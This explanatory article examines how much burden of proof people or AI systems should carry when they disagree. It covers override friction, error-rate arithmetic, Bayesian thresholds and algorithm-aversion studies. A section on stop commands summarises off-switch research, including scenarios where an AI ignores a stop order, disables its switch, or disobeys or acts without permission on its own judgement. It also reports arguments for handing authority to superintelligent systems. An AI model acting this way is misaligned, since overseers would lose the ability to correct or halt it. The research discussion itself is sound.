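# Who should carry the burden of proof when a human and an AI disagree

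## What it means to place the burden of proof on the human or on the AI

When a person and an AI system disagree about a decision, the burden of proof falls on whichever side must produce reasons or evidence before its answer prevails. Doctors, judges, loan officers and many others now make decisions after seeing a computer system's answer, which may come from a fixed set of rules, a points formula or a large AI model. In many settings a person still signs the decision, and a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation is called an override. The system's designers shape the result before any disagreement arises, because its screens and rules determine which side has to do the extra work.

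A doctor wants to prescribe the antibiotic clarithromycin to a patient whose record lists simvastatin, a common cholesterol drug. The prescribing software warns against the combination because clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin, which can then build up and damage muscle. The doctor may have overlooked the interaction, or may have just told the patient to stop taking simvastatin until the antibiotic course ends, a sensible plan that nobody has entered in the record yet. The software gives the same warning in both cases, and its designers had to choose what happens next without knowing which case would apply.

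The software can show the warning in a side panel and let the prescription go through as soon as the doctor signs. This doesn't delay the careful doctor, but the forgetful one may never look at the panel. If the software instead holds the prescription until the doctor types a reason, the forgetful doctor will probably notice the mistake, and the careful one only has to write a line. A hospital can also set the software to refuse the order outright, which protects the patient who is still taking simvastatin but denies the other patient a drug that would have been safe. Or the hospital can send the warning to a pharmacist, in which case it has no effect unless the pharmacist decides to raise it.

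### Final say, burden and standard

These designs differ in who has the final say, who must give reasons, and how strong those reasons must be. A criminal trial separates these three things, which people often confuse. The jury has the final say. The prosecution carries the burden of proof, so a defendant can stay silent and still win. The standard of proof, which is how strong the reasons must be, is high. The prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a claimant in a civil case usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not.

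A doctor who must type a reason to override the software has the final say but also carries the burden of proof. The weight of that burden depends on the standard of proof. If the software accepts any string of characters, a single full stop is enough. If a pharmacist reads the reason and can reject it, the standard is higher and the pharmacist has part of the final say. So a rule that keeps the final say with people, such as the European Union's requirement that overseers of high-risk AI systems be able to override them, does not settle how much work an override may take.

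The burden can also rest on the AI. A hospital might require a record of how often the software has been right on checked cases of a stated kind before letting it interrupt anyone. Or the designers might require the system to display grounds for its answer in the case at hand. Such grounds need a standard too, because people can find them persuasive even when they carry no information. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people online to judge used-car prices with the help of an AI that combined one assessment from photographs with another from the car's specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether the two assessments agreed or conflicted, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct. Participants still followed the advice more often when they could see the assessments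 agree, while seeing them conflict did not change what people decided. Judging used-car prices is very different from hospital work, but the experiment shows that a display can appear to meet the AI's burden without helping the user tell good advice from bad.

### From information to automation

Override friction is any time or effort people must spend, permission they must get, or blame they risk when they override an AI. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the economist Alex Albright's four-step scale of decision systems. People get no algorithmic information at the first step, predictions at the second, and predictions with recommendations at the third. At the fourth, an algorithm-based rule dictates the outcome. Most of the designs that hospitals and other organisations argue about fall between a recommendation and a binding rule, so a finer scale is useful.

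The burden on the doctor is lightest when the screen only shows the interaction between the two drugs and leaves the conclusion to the doctor. A default adds a little work. The order form might open with a different antibiotic already filled in, and a doctor who wants clarithromycin has to change it. The next level is an acknowledgement, where the doctor must click to dismiss the warning, and the level after that requires a stated reason. Both are soft stops, warnings that the user can dismiss without anyone else's help.

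A hard stop is a block that the user cannot override alone. In the milder form, a second person, such as a pharmacist or a senior colleague, can approve a doctor's drug order. In the strict form, nobody can approve it, so the doctor has to choose another drug. Hospitals have tested hard stops in field trials. Full automation goes furthest, because the system acts without using any human answer.

The order of the rungs is only approximate. Fifty warnings a day that each need one click may burden a doctor more than a single phone call to the pharmacy, and having to write a reason that a manager will read next month may be a heavier burden than needing approval from a colleague who approves everything. Friction can also exist off the screen. Judges in Kentucky already received a risk level for each defendant when a 2011 law added a recommendation to set no money bail for people at low or moderate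 risk. McKay reports that their decisions changed although the predictions had not. Albright interprets this to mean that some of the blame for a release that went wrong could now fall on the legislature. On that reading, the law made following the recommendation less risky for the judge, and departing from it relatively riskier, without adding a click or form.

Designers can also make it harder to agree with the AI. A doctor might have to enter a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, or answer a question about the case before accepting the AI's diagnosis. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. In the earlier work that Mishra and colleagues review, it reduces over-reliance on AI advice and demands more effort from the user. A system could require extra steps whether the doctor accepts or rejects the AI's diagnosis, so that the doctor has to stop and think either way.

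### Four outcomes and one error rate

Whether this helps depends on which of the AI's answers people override. If a case has only two possible answers, each decision has four possible outcomes: the person accepts a right answer, accepts a wrong one, overrides a right one, or overrides a wrong one.

| | The person follows the AI | The person overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | Correct adherence (decision right) | Detrimental override (decision wrong) |
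| The AI was wrong | Detrimental adherence (decision wrong) | Corrective override (decision right) |

Researchers can easily induce detrimental adherence by giving clinicians flawed AI advice. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a trial in Lahore by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in AI worked through six written cases. In one, a woman's symptoms and blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, but the researchers had planted an AI suggestion of ALS, a different and fatal disease, that cited a test result the physicians had never received. Physicians who had access to flawed suggestions on three of the six cases averaged 73.3% on a score of diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those whose suggestions were all accurate. This gap reflects both the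 harm of bad advice and the loss of good advice. In a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, which Bihorac also describes, 457 American clinicians were 11.3 percentage points less accurate when they saw systematically biased AI predictions than when they worked unaided.

The joint error rate is the share of final decisions that are wrong once human and AI have both played their part. In the table it is detrimental adherence plus detrimental overrides, divided by all decisions. Since the AI's own errors end either in detrimental adherence or in a corrective override, the same quantity has a second form:

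joint error rate = AI's error rate − corrective overrides + detrimental overrides,

with each term a share of all decisions. Human review lowers the error rate below what the AI would manage alone exactly when corrective overrides outnumber detrimental ones. (With more than two possible answers a person can also replace one wrong answer with another. Such an override adds to neither count, and the decision stays wrong.)

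Neither the override rate nor the AI's accuracy can measure success. Suppose two hospitals use the same software on 1,000 prescriptions each. In each hospital, the software is right on 900 of them and the doctors override it 100 times. In the first, 60 of the overrides are corrective and 40 detrimental, which leaves 100 − 60 + 40 = 80 wrong decisions. In the second, 20 are corrective and 80 detrimental, which leaves 160. The second hospital makes twice as many errors as the first, even though the software's accuracy and the number of overrides are the same in both.

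Suppose both hospitals start to require a written reason for each override, and this halves both corrective and detrimental overrides. Errors rise from 80 to 90 in the first hospital and fall from 160 to 130 in the second. A requirement that discourages both kinds of override in equal proportion moves the joint error rate towards that of the AI alone, so it helps only if the hospital's error rate was higher than the AI's to begin with. To do better than this, the requirement has to deter detrimental overrides more than corrective ones. Asking for a written reason might do so if doctors with a good reason find it easy to write down and doctors without one reconsider. It might do the reverse if the doctors with good reasons are the busy ones.

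In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments and distinguish over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. They point out that a high rate of agreement with the AI reveals little about either, since someone who accepts all the advice of an accurate system will score well without using their own judgement. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices, so the results are weaker evidence about experienced doctors or judges than about people new to the task.

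The joint error rate is not enough by itself. Mishra and colleagues note that a team can gain the same accuracy by accepting correct advice more often or by getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and only the breakdown into four outcomes can distinguish the two. They also cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The joint error rate therefore needs to be compared with both the AI's error rate alone and the human's error rate alone.

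The rate counts all errors as equal, although a fatal drug reaction is worse than an unnecessary switch of antibiotic. Also, often nobody learns which cell of the table a decision belongs in. McKay observes that in bail and loan decisions, mistakes become visible only after the lenient choice. A released defendant may fail to appear in court, but no one can observe whether a detained defendant would have appeared. Similarly, the doctor who obeys the warning about clarithromycin will not find out whether the drug would have done any harm.

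### Why the question has sharpened

When people were clearly better than the software, it was reasonable to design warnings that were easy to dismiss. In some tasks, people are no longer clearly better. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses patients step by step. The system simulates a panel of clinical experts, chooses questions and tests, and revises its hypotheses as results arrive, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced the test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters. The doctor or AI must request information from a separate language model that holds the case file, and can choose when to commit to an answer.

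EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the AI found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the benchmark's complex cases. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%. Scores like these weaken the case for letting a doctor dismiss the AI's answer without having to justify it. If the AI is right in 83 cases out of 100, overrides could correct at most 17 decisions and could spoil as many as 83.

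But the study did not measure a joint error rate. It compared the AI with individual physicians, not specialist teams, and did not test what happens when a doctor sees the AI's diagnosis and must decide whether to override it. It also could not show patient outcomes. Outside a simulation, doctors sometimes know things that are missing from the file, as with the paused simvastatin. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study with a Boston hospital in which patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. That study will test accuracy better, but it still won't test what happens when doctors can override the AI.

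Doctors already disagree about what should follow. In the opinion piece *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030*, Emanuel et al. (2026) predict that within a few years, involving a doctor will, on balance, make the results of some tasks worse. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) accepts that AI will learn to make sense of messy real cases but thinks Emanuel et al. neglect what physicians contribute besides diagnosing and choosing treatments. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reported in August on a framework in which the American Medical Association insists that doctors stay central to care and that humans remain in the loop.

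The companies that build the most capable models had the same disagreement in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. This argument in effect moves the burden of proof to the person who wants to keep control once measured accuracy passes some point. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly opposed a handover. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

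Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) recounts that he said an Axios report blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Most disputes about overriding concern particular tasks, where people can count errors and the car statistics are at least the right kind of evidence. But Mills also quotes Amodei as saying that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. For someone who takes that view, a joint error rate measures how much accuracy is lost when people keep the final say but doesn't settle whether that loss is acceptable.

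## What probability theory says about who should prevail

How much accuracy people give up by keeping the final say depends on how often they disagree with the AI and how often the AI is right when they do. Take an AI that answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time, and a person who is right 80% of the time. Assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning the person is no more likely to be wrong on a case the AI gets wrong than on any other. Out of 1,000 cases, both are right in 720, both are wrong in 20, only the AI is right in 180, and only the person is right in 80. They therefore disagree in 260 cases, and the AI is right in 69% of those.

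The AI is right 90% of the time overall, but less often when the person disagrees with it, because the disagreement is itself evidence that the AI is wrong. When they agree, their answer is more likely to be right. They give the same answer in 740 cases and are right in 720 of them, or 97%.

If nobody knows anything beyond the two averages, the AI's answer should prevail in every disagreement. That leaves 100 errors, compared with 200 if the person always prevailed. A referee who always picked the right side would leave only 20. Overrides are meant to catch the other 80 cases, in which the person is right and the AI is wrong.

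Catching them takes some knowledge of the case at hand. Suppose the AI and the person can each attach a probability to their answer, and that these probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence turn out right 90% of the time. Call the AI's confidence in this case p and the person's h. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, then in a disagreement

odds that the AI is right = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [h / (1 − h)].

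With 90% and 80%, this gives odds of 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25 to 1, which is 69% as before. The person should override the AI exactly when h is greater than p. For example, a doctor who is 95% sure, facing an AI that is 90% sure, has a 68% chance of being right.

Most diseases are rare, so yes and no are seldom equally likely in medicine. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that 0.1% of patients have. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of true cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. One flag on its own means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two independent flags mean 83.1%. If one flags the patient and the other does not, the same figures give a chance of about 2%, whichever one raised the flag. Comparing their records cannot settle the dispute because they are equally accurate here, but the disease is so rare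 that "healthy" is the likelier answer whether it comes from the doctor or the AI.

A 2% chance of disease may still justify another test if missing the disease is bad enough. Similarly, when one error is worse than the other, the confidence a doctor needs to override an AI rises for some overrides and falls for others. If the AI in the earlier example is 90% confident, and letting a dangerous prescription through is three times as bad as blocking a safe one, the doctor should dismiss the AI's warning only when more than 96% sure that the prescription is safe. When the AI raises no objection, the doctor should stop the prescription when more than 75% sure that it is dangerous. If the two errors were equally bad, both thresholds would be 90%. A hospital applying this reasoning would therefore make it harder to dismiss an alarm than to raise one, at least where missing a danger is the worse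 error.

### What friction does to accuracy

People do not override every time they would have answered differently. Seeing the AI's answer changes some minds, and override friction discourages some of the people who still disagree. Let g be the share of cases that people override among the 8% in which the AI is wrong and the person's own answer is right. Let f be the share they override among the 18% in which the AI is right and the person's own answer is wrong. If nobody overrides an answer they agree with, then

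joint accuracy = 0.90 + 0.08g − 0.18f.

Overrides raise accuracy above the AI's own 90% only if g is more than 2.25 times f, the same figure as the odds in the AI's favour when the two disagree. The higher those odds, the more selective people have to be for their overrides to help.

| Overrides before friction | What friction does | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective (g = 0.75, f = 0.25) | Halves both | 91.5% | 90.8% |
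| Unselective (g = 0.60, f = 0.50) | Halves both | 85.8% | 87.9% |
| Selective (g = 0.75, f = 0.25) | Deters mainly bad overrides (g = 0.70, f = 0.10) | 91.5% | 93.8% |
| Unselective (g = 0.60, f = 0.50) | Deters mainly bad overrides (g = 0.55, f = 0.20) | 85.8% | 90.8% |
| Selective (g = 0.75, f = 0.25) | Deters mainly good overrides (g = 0.35, f = 0.20) | 91.5% | 89.2% |

As with the two hospitals earlier, halving both kinds of override only moves accuracy closer to the AI's 90%, whether the group started above or below it. Deterring mainly bad overrides helps both groups. In the last row, the form or phone call has put off the people with good grounds, and a team that used to beat the AI now does worse than the AI would alone.

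When the AI is more accurate, overrides have to be more selective to improve the result. At 97% accuracy, with the same person, the formula becomes 0.97 + 0.024g − 0.194f, so overriding improves accuracy only if g is more than about eight times f. This is the main argument from probability for tying friction to measured accuracy. The formula leaves out the minutes people spend on forms and phone calls, which a hospital would have to count separately.

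### When both have seen the same evidence

Independent errors are unlikely in practice, since a doctor and an AI often look at the same scan and have learned from the same textbooks. If their accuracy stays at 80% and 90% but both are wrong in 80 cases out of 1,000 instead of 20, the person is right and the AI wrong in only 20 cases, while the AI is right and the person wrong in 120. Disagreements become rarer, and the AI is right in 86% of them. Joint accuracy becomes 0.90 + 0.02g − 0.12f, so even flawless overriding would reach only 92%, down from 98%. Agreement also becomes much weaker evidence that an answer is correct. The two now give the same answer in 860 cases and are right in 780 of them, or 91%, barely better than the AI alone.

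People often fail to make this correction. Economists call the mistake correlation neglect, which means treating two sources that rest on the same evidence as separate confirmation. Amin and colleagues modeled mathematically how it affects a person with an AI adviser. In the model, the person and the AI each average noisy clues about an unknown quantity, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Seeing the AI's estimate could never make a person do worse if they allowed for the overlap correctly, but people who ignore it count the shared clues twice.

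The AI's estimate improves even this person's decisions when the overlap is less than half, but a weak AI makes them worse when the overlap is greater. Suppose the overlap is 60% and the person's clues carry as much information as their background knowledge. In the model, an AI with a fifth as much information as the person's clues raises the person's average squared error from 0.500 to 0.504. An AI with as much information as the person lowers it to 0.467, which is better than either does alone. Once the AI has more than about 1.2 times the person's information, it does better by itself than the person does with its help. If the overlap exceeds 75% in this example, the assisted person never does better than the better of the two working alone.

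Amin and colleagues conclude that, as AI improves, automation will eventually outperform people using AI if they do not get better at using it. That result depends entirely on double counting, since in the same model a person who weighed the evidence properly would always add something. Making overrides harder does not reduce double counting when the doctor and the AI agree, because there is nothing to override. Amin and colleagues propose training AI systems to predict what people miss, and teaching people, or designing screens that help them, to stop counting shared evidence twice. They leave measuring the overlap in real settings such as medical diagnosis to later work, so nobody can tell from the model which side of the 50% line a given hospital is on.

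### Average accuracy and the broken leg

An accurate average can still be a poor guide to a single case. Suppose the AI's 90% comes from 800 routine cases in which it is right 99% of the time and 200 unusual ones in which it is right 54% of the time, while the person is right 80% of the time on both. There are still 260 disagreements, and the AI is still right in 180 of them. But in the unusual cases, the person is right in 77% of the disagreements. If the AI prevails on routine cases and the person on unusual ones, joint accuracy is 95.2%, more than five percentage points higher than if the AI prevails on all of them.

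To use such a rule, a hospital must tell the two kinds of case apart in advance and have enough checked cases of each kind to trust the figures. It must also know how well its own staff do on the cases where the AI is unsure, which it can learn only from experiments.

The psychologist Gordon Allport rejected this way of reasoning. He argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. Paul Meehl quoted Allport in a 1954 book that compared clinicians' judgement with statistical formulas. Meehl trusted formulas far more than Allport did, but he also gave the classic argument for sometimes overriding them. If a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and we learn that the professor has just broken a leg, no sensible person would stick with the formula.

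Probability theory supports Meehl's view and also shows how strong the new fact has to be. The formula gives odds of 9 to 1 that the professor will go out, so a new fact should reverse the prediction only if it is more than nine times as likely when the professor stays home as when the professor goes out. A broken leg easily meets that threshold. A report that the professor looked tired at lunch might be twice as likely on a night in, which would lower the odds to 4.5 to 1 and leave the prediction unchanged. To override an AI that is right 97% of the time, the fact would have to be more than 32 times as likely when the AI is wrong as when it is right. The standard of proof for an override therefore rises steeply with the AI's accuracy.

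The doctor who has told a patient to stop taking simvastatin knows a decisive fact that is missing from the record, as in the broken-leg case. Some reasons for overriding are weaker. In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl himself argued that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones.

A small number of false exceptions can cancel the benefit of the real ones. Suppose that 20 cases in 1,000 contain a real broken leg and the AI is wrong in all of them. The person spots all 20, but also overrides the AI in 60 ordinary cases for reasons that seemed just as good. The AI is right in 900 of the other 980 cases, so about 55 of those 60 overrides spoil a right answer and about 5 correct a wrong one. Accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. About 24 false sightings would have been enough to cancel the gain from the 20 real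 ones.

Both sides of this old argument can therefore be right, and they differ over how many exceptions are real and how many are imagined. Based on this argument, a person required to give a reason for overruling the AI should probably have to cite a fact that the AI did not have. A doctor with only a hunch would find that hard to do.

### The effort of working out an answer

The rule that people should override when they are more confident than the AI takes it for granted that they have worked out an answer of their own. Doing so takes effort, and Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that this alone can make a rational person defer too much. In their model, a person who sees the AI's advice can accept it or solve the case independently. A right decision earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and solving the case costs effort λ. The person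 does best by accepting the advice whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β),

where P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person would be right about the case. If the reward and penalty add up to 10 and the effort costs 1, someone who would be right 85% of the time will accept advice that is right only 75% of the time. This person has perfect information and makes no mistake. The extra ten points of accuracy are simply not worth the trouble to the person deciding, although they may be worth a great deal to the patient.

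If the model is right, a hospital that introduces a form for overriding the AI makes disagreeing harder for people who already defer more than the accuracy figures justify. A doctor who has already thought through a case may fill in the form anyway, but expecting the form may stop doctors from starting to think it through. Holstein and colleagues worry most about medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where heavy caseloads make extra effort harder and pay may not reflect the value of an independent opinion.

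Their remedy is a bonus for people who solve a case themselves and get it right. A bonus of λ / P_H exactly cancels the pull towards the AI. They tested this on 180 people recruited online, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. On a third of the images people usually did better than the AI, on a third the AI did better, and on the rest they were about equal. One group earned six pence for each right answer, however they reached it. A second earned three pence for each right answer, plus three more if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. The third group also earned three pence, with a six-pence bonus available only when the AI's confidence was low.

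| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

The bonuses clearly changed how often people relied on the AI, but their effect on accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report that the differences in accuracy were statistically significant after they weighted the participants, but the overall gain from the targeted bonus was one percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from chance in an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60. The last row shows that many people with a bonus on every image gamed the payment by saying they would solve an image themselves and then entering the answer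 the AI had just given them. The targeted bonus also raised mental load, and that group finished about 24 images on average, compared with 25 for the group with no bonus.

Still, the direction of the results fits the friction formula. Rewarding independence everywhere did slightly more harm than good, while rewarding it only where the AI was unsure seems to have directed people's effort to where it was useful. By the same logic, friction would be light where the AI is unsure and heavier where it is confident and its past confidence has proved justified.

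### Why a stop command is different

In all these calculations, the person and the AI share a goal and disagree about the facts. People also need to be able to stop an AI because they suspect that it is pursuing the wrong goal. An accuracy record, which measures how often the AI's answers matched a checked standard, is little help with that suspicion. An AI with a slightly wrong goal will match the standard just as often as a sound one if both goals call for the same answers in the cases that people checked. People need the stop command for cases where the goals call for different answers. An AI that resisted the command because it is usually right would be relying on its own measure of "right", which is what is in doubt.

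The best-known mathematical treatment of stop commands gives the AI a reason to accept them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to allow or stop it. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is uncertain what that is. If the human stops the plan exactly when it would do harm, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting. The robot can infer from a stop order that the plan was bad by the human's standard, which is the only standard it has.

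*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, while asking first is worth 18, because Alice will refuse whenever the value is negative. Even if the range is −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90% sure she wants the hotel, asking is still slightly better, at 40.5 compared with 40 for booking at once.

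But in the second case, asking is only slightly better. If Alice's reply came out wrong 2% of the time, because she slipped or Rob misheard, asking would be worth about 39.7 and Rob would do better to book. In the first case, where Rob is much less sure, asking remains the better choice until about 31% of replies are wrong. So the robot's willingness to defer depends on how uncertain it is compared with how error-prone it takes the human to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this and give an example where it seems right: a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also warn that designers cannot fix the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because such a robot is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its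 switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) make the most general case for disobedience. Their robot receives a series of orders from a human who sometimes gives the wrong one. It infers from the orders what the human seems to care about and does whatever serves that best. They prove that with a correct model of the human, this robot does at least as well as one that obeys every order, and that blind obedience is optimal only if the human never errs. Any gain comes from disobeying, since a robot that always obeys can do no better than the person giving the orders.

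The result reverses when the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, such a robot obeys less than it should and can do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model includes irrelevant extras errs towards obedience and still does better than the blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain them. If it can't, the robot goes on obeying. This puts the burden of proof on the machine, which must show that it understands the people it works for. A record of correct answers does not establish that. Milli and colleagues think robots should err on the side of obedience until they can pass such tests reliably.

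Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, doubts that any robot should decide for itself whether to obey a stop order. In Carey's example, an AI has the right goal with probability 90%. In the other 10% of cases, a programming error has flipped a sign, so the AI counts a large loss as a gain. The faulty AI has no doubt about its goal, so it ignores the order to stop. As a result, the human loses 50 units in 5% of all runs, an average loss of 2.5 units per run. The human can gain at most 2 units in any run, so using this AI leaves the human worse off on average. If the designers instead hard-code the AI to obey the stop order, the human can gain 0.9 units on average.

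Carey argues that a stop button is for when everything else has failed, so it should depend on one small part that engineers can verify, not on the AI's whole model of human wishes. Even that isn't enough if the AI can avoid the situation in which the button works, as in a variant of the example where a faulty AI takes a route on which the human never gets the chance to press it. Neth adds that some AI systems may not value the information in a stop order at all. The proof that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximises its expected payoff and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. A system built to be especially cautious about worst cases can rationally prefer not to ask.

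A different objection applies even when the human is perfectly rational and the AI's goal is exactly right. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) considers an AI that knows things the human does not. In one example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows which of the two its code suits. Running new code on the old system crashes the computer, whereas old code on the new system just fails. If the AI always asks before running code, the pair can average a payoff of at most 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, they average 1.75. The best policy for both of them therefore has the AI sometimes act without waiting for permission.

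This example does give an AI with better information a reason to act alone, but it assumes that the AI and the human share goals, and a person who can stop the AI may be unsure that they do. That reason also depends on what the AI can tell the human. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, leaving the whole decision to the human does not make the outcome worse. Partial communication is less reliable and can even make the AI defer less often.

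The harm done by stopping also matters. If a needless stop does 1 unit of harm and failing to stop a harmful AI does 50, the AI should carry on only if there is more than a 98% chance that the order is a mistake. Cutting the power to a car on a motorway may do far more than 1 unit of harm, so a good design would have the car pull over safely instead of arguing about who is right.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) points to another weakness that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already flagged. If the AI can learn what people want from some other source, it may do better to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide, so its deference lasts only as long as the human is the best source available. *The Veto Variable* contrasts this with a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that does not rely on uncertainty. Thornley would build an AI with no preference between running for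 a longer and a shorter time. If engineers could build it, such an AI would have nothing to gain from resisting a stop command, however good its record.

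## Laboratory experiments on why people reject or accept an algorithm

Any rule about overriding an AI has to work for people who already have opinions about it, many of which come from watching it make mistakes. Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for preferring human judgement to a more accurate algorithm. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments designed to find out when it arises.

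In the first experiment, 361 people acting as business school admissions officers were asked to predict real students' class percentiles from eight facts, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Some people first made 15 unpaid practice predictions and saw how far off they were. Others saw the model's predictions and errors, saw both their own and the model's, or skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

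Relying on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for relying on their own predictions. But participants who had seen the model make predictions chose it less often than those who had not. The same happened when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It also happened when the alternative to the model was another participant's predictions. Across the five experiments, 83% of participants who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, but people who saw both were still among the least likely to choose it.

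Participants were more forgiving of human mistakes. Seeing the model's errors lowered their confidence in the model in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing the larger human errors lowered their confidence in the human in only one. Most participants who said they were equally confident in both bet on the human, especially if they had watched the model perform, so in effect they placed the burden of proof on the model.

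One reason may be that people expected far too much of the model. In one version of the airline task, people who had seen no predictions guessed that the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it did so for only six. Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and, in the admissions task, at spotting exceptions. The belief about exceptions is Meehl's broken-leg argument, but it did not apply here because the participants had no information about the students that the model lacked.

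Dietvorst (2025) has since proposed another explanation. The 16 studies in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* suggest that people often care more about being almost exactly right than about the size of their errors. People with that preference have less reason to value a model whose main advantage is smaller errors. This can't fully explain the 2015 results, though, because those participants thought the model was more likely than a person to be exactly right, and many still bet on the person.

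### Letting people change the forecast a little

Participants in 2015 had to accept all of the model's predictions or none, so the experiments measured whether people adopt a tool, not whether they override it case by case. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could override it within limits.

In their first experiment, 288 people predicted the percentile scores of 20 real high-school students on a maths test. They learned beforehand that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unaltered ones, only 32% chose the model. 76% chose it when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% chose it when they could completely overrule 10 of the 20. Another group made no such choice, but saw the model's forecast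 for each student and could use it as much or as little as they liked.

Every group that could change the model's forecasts made smaller errors, on average, than the group that could not. The difference came from how many people used the model, since the group that could not change its forecasts was no worse at forecasting. People who chose the model and could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 4.7 on average, and those with complete freedom moved it by 8.2. When people made forecasts without seeing the model's, theirs differed from the model's by nearly 19 percentiles.

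Later experiments varied the amount of freedom. The airline results in the table come from an earlier manuscript of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*.

| Task | What people could change if they chose the model | Chose the model | Average error compared with "nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, 288 people | Nothing | 32% | – |
| | Each forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | Smaller |
| | 10 of 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% | Smaller |
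| Test scores, 816 people | Nothing | 47% | – |
| | Each forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% | Smaller |
| | Each forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% | Smaller |
| | Each forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% | Smaller |
| Airline passengers, 1,040 people | Nothing | 47% | – |
| | Each forecast, by up to 5 ranks | 75% | Slightly smaller, perhaps by chance |
| | 10 of 20 forecasts, by any amount | 77% | About the same |

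Allowing people to adjust the model's forecasts by only two percentiles on a scale of a hundred attracted almost as many users as allowing ten. In the experiment in the last row, letting people overrule half of the airline forecasts attracted as many users as a small cap on adjustments did, but accuracy did not improve. Some people who used the model made forecasts far from the model's when they were allowed to change them, and those who turned it down forecast especially badly.

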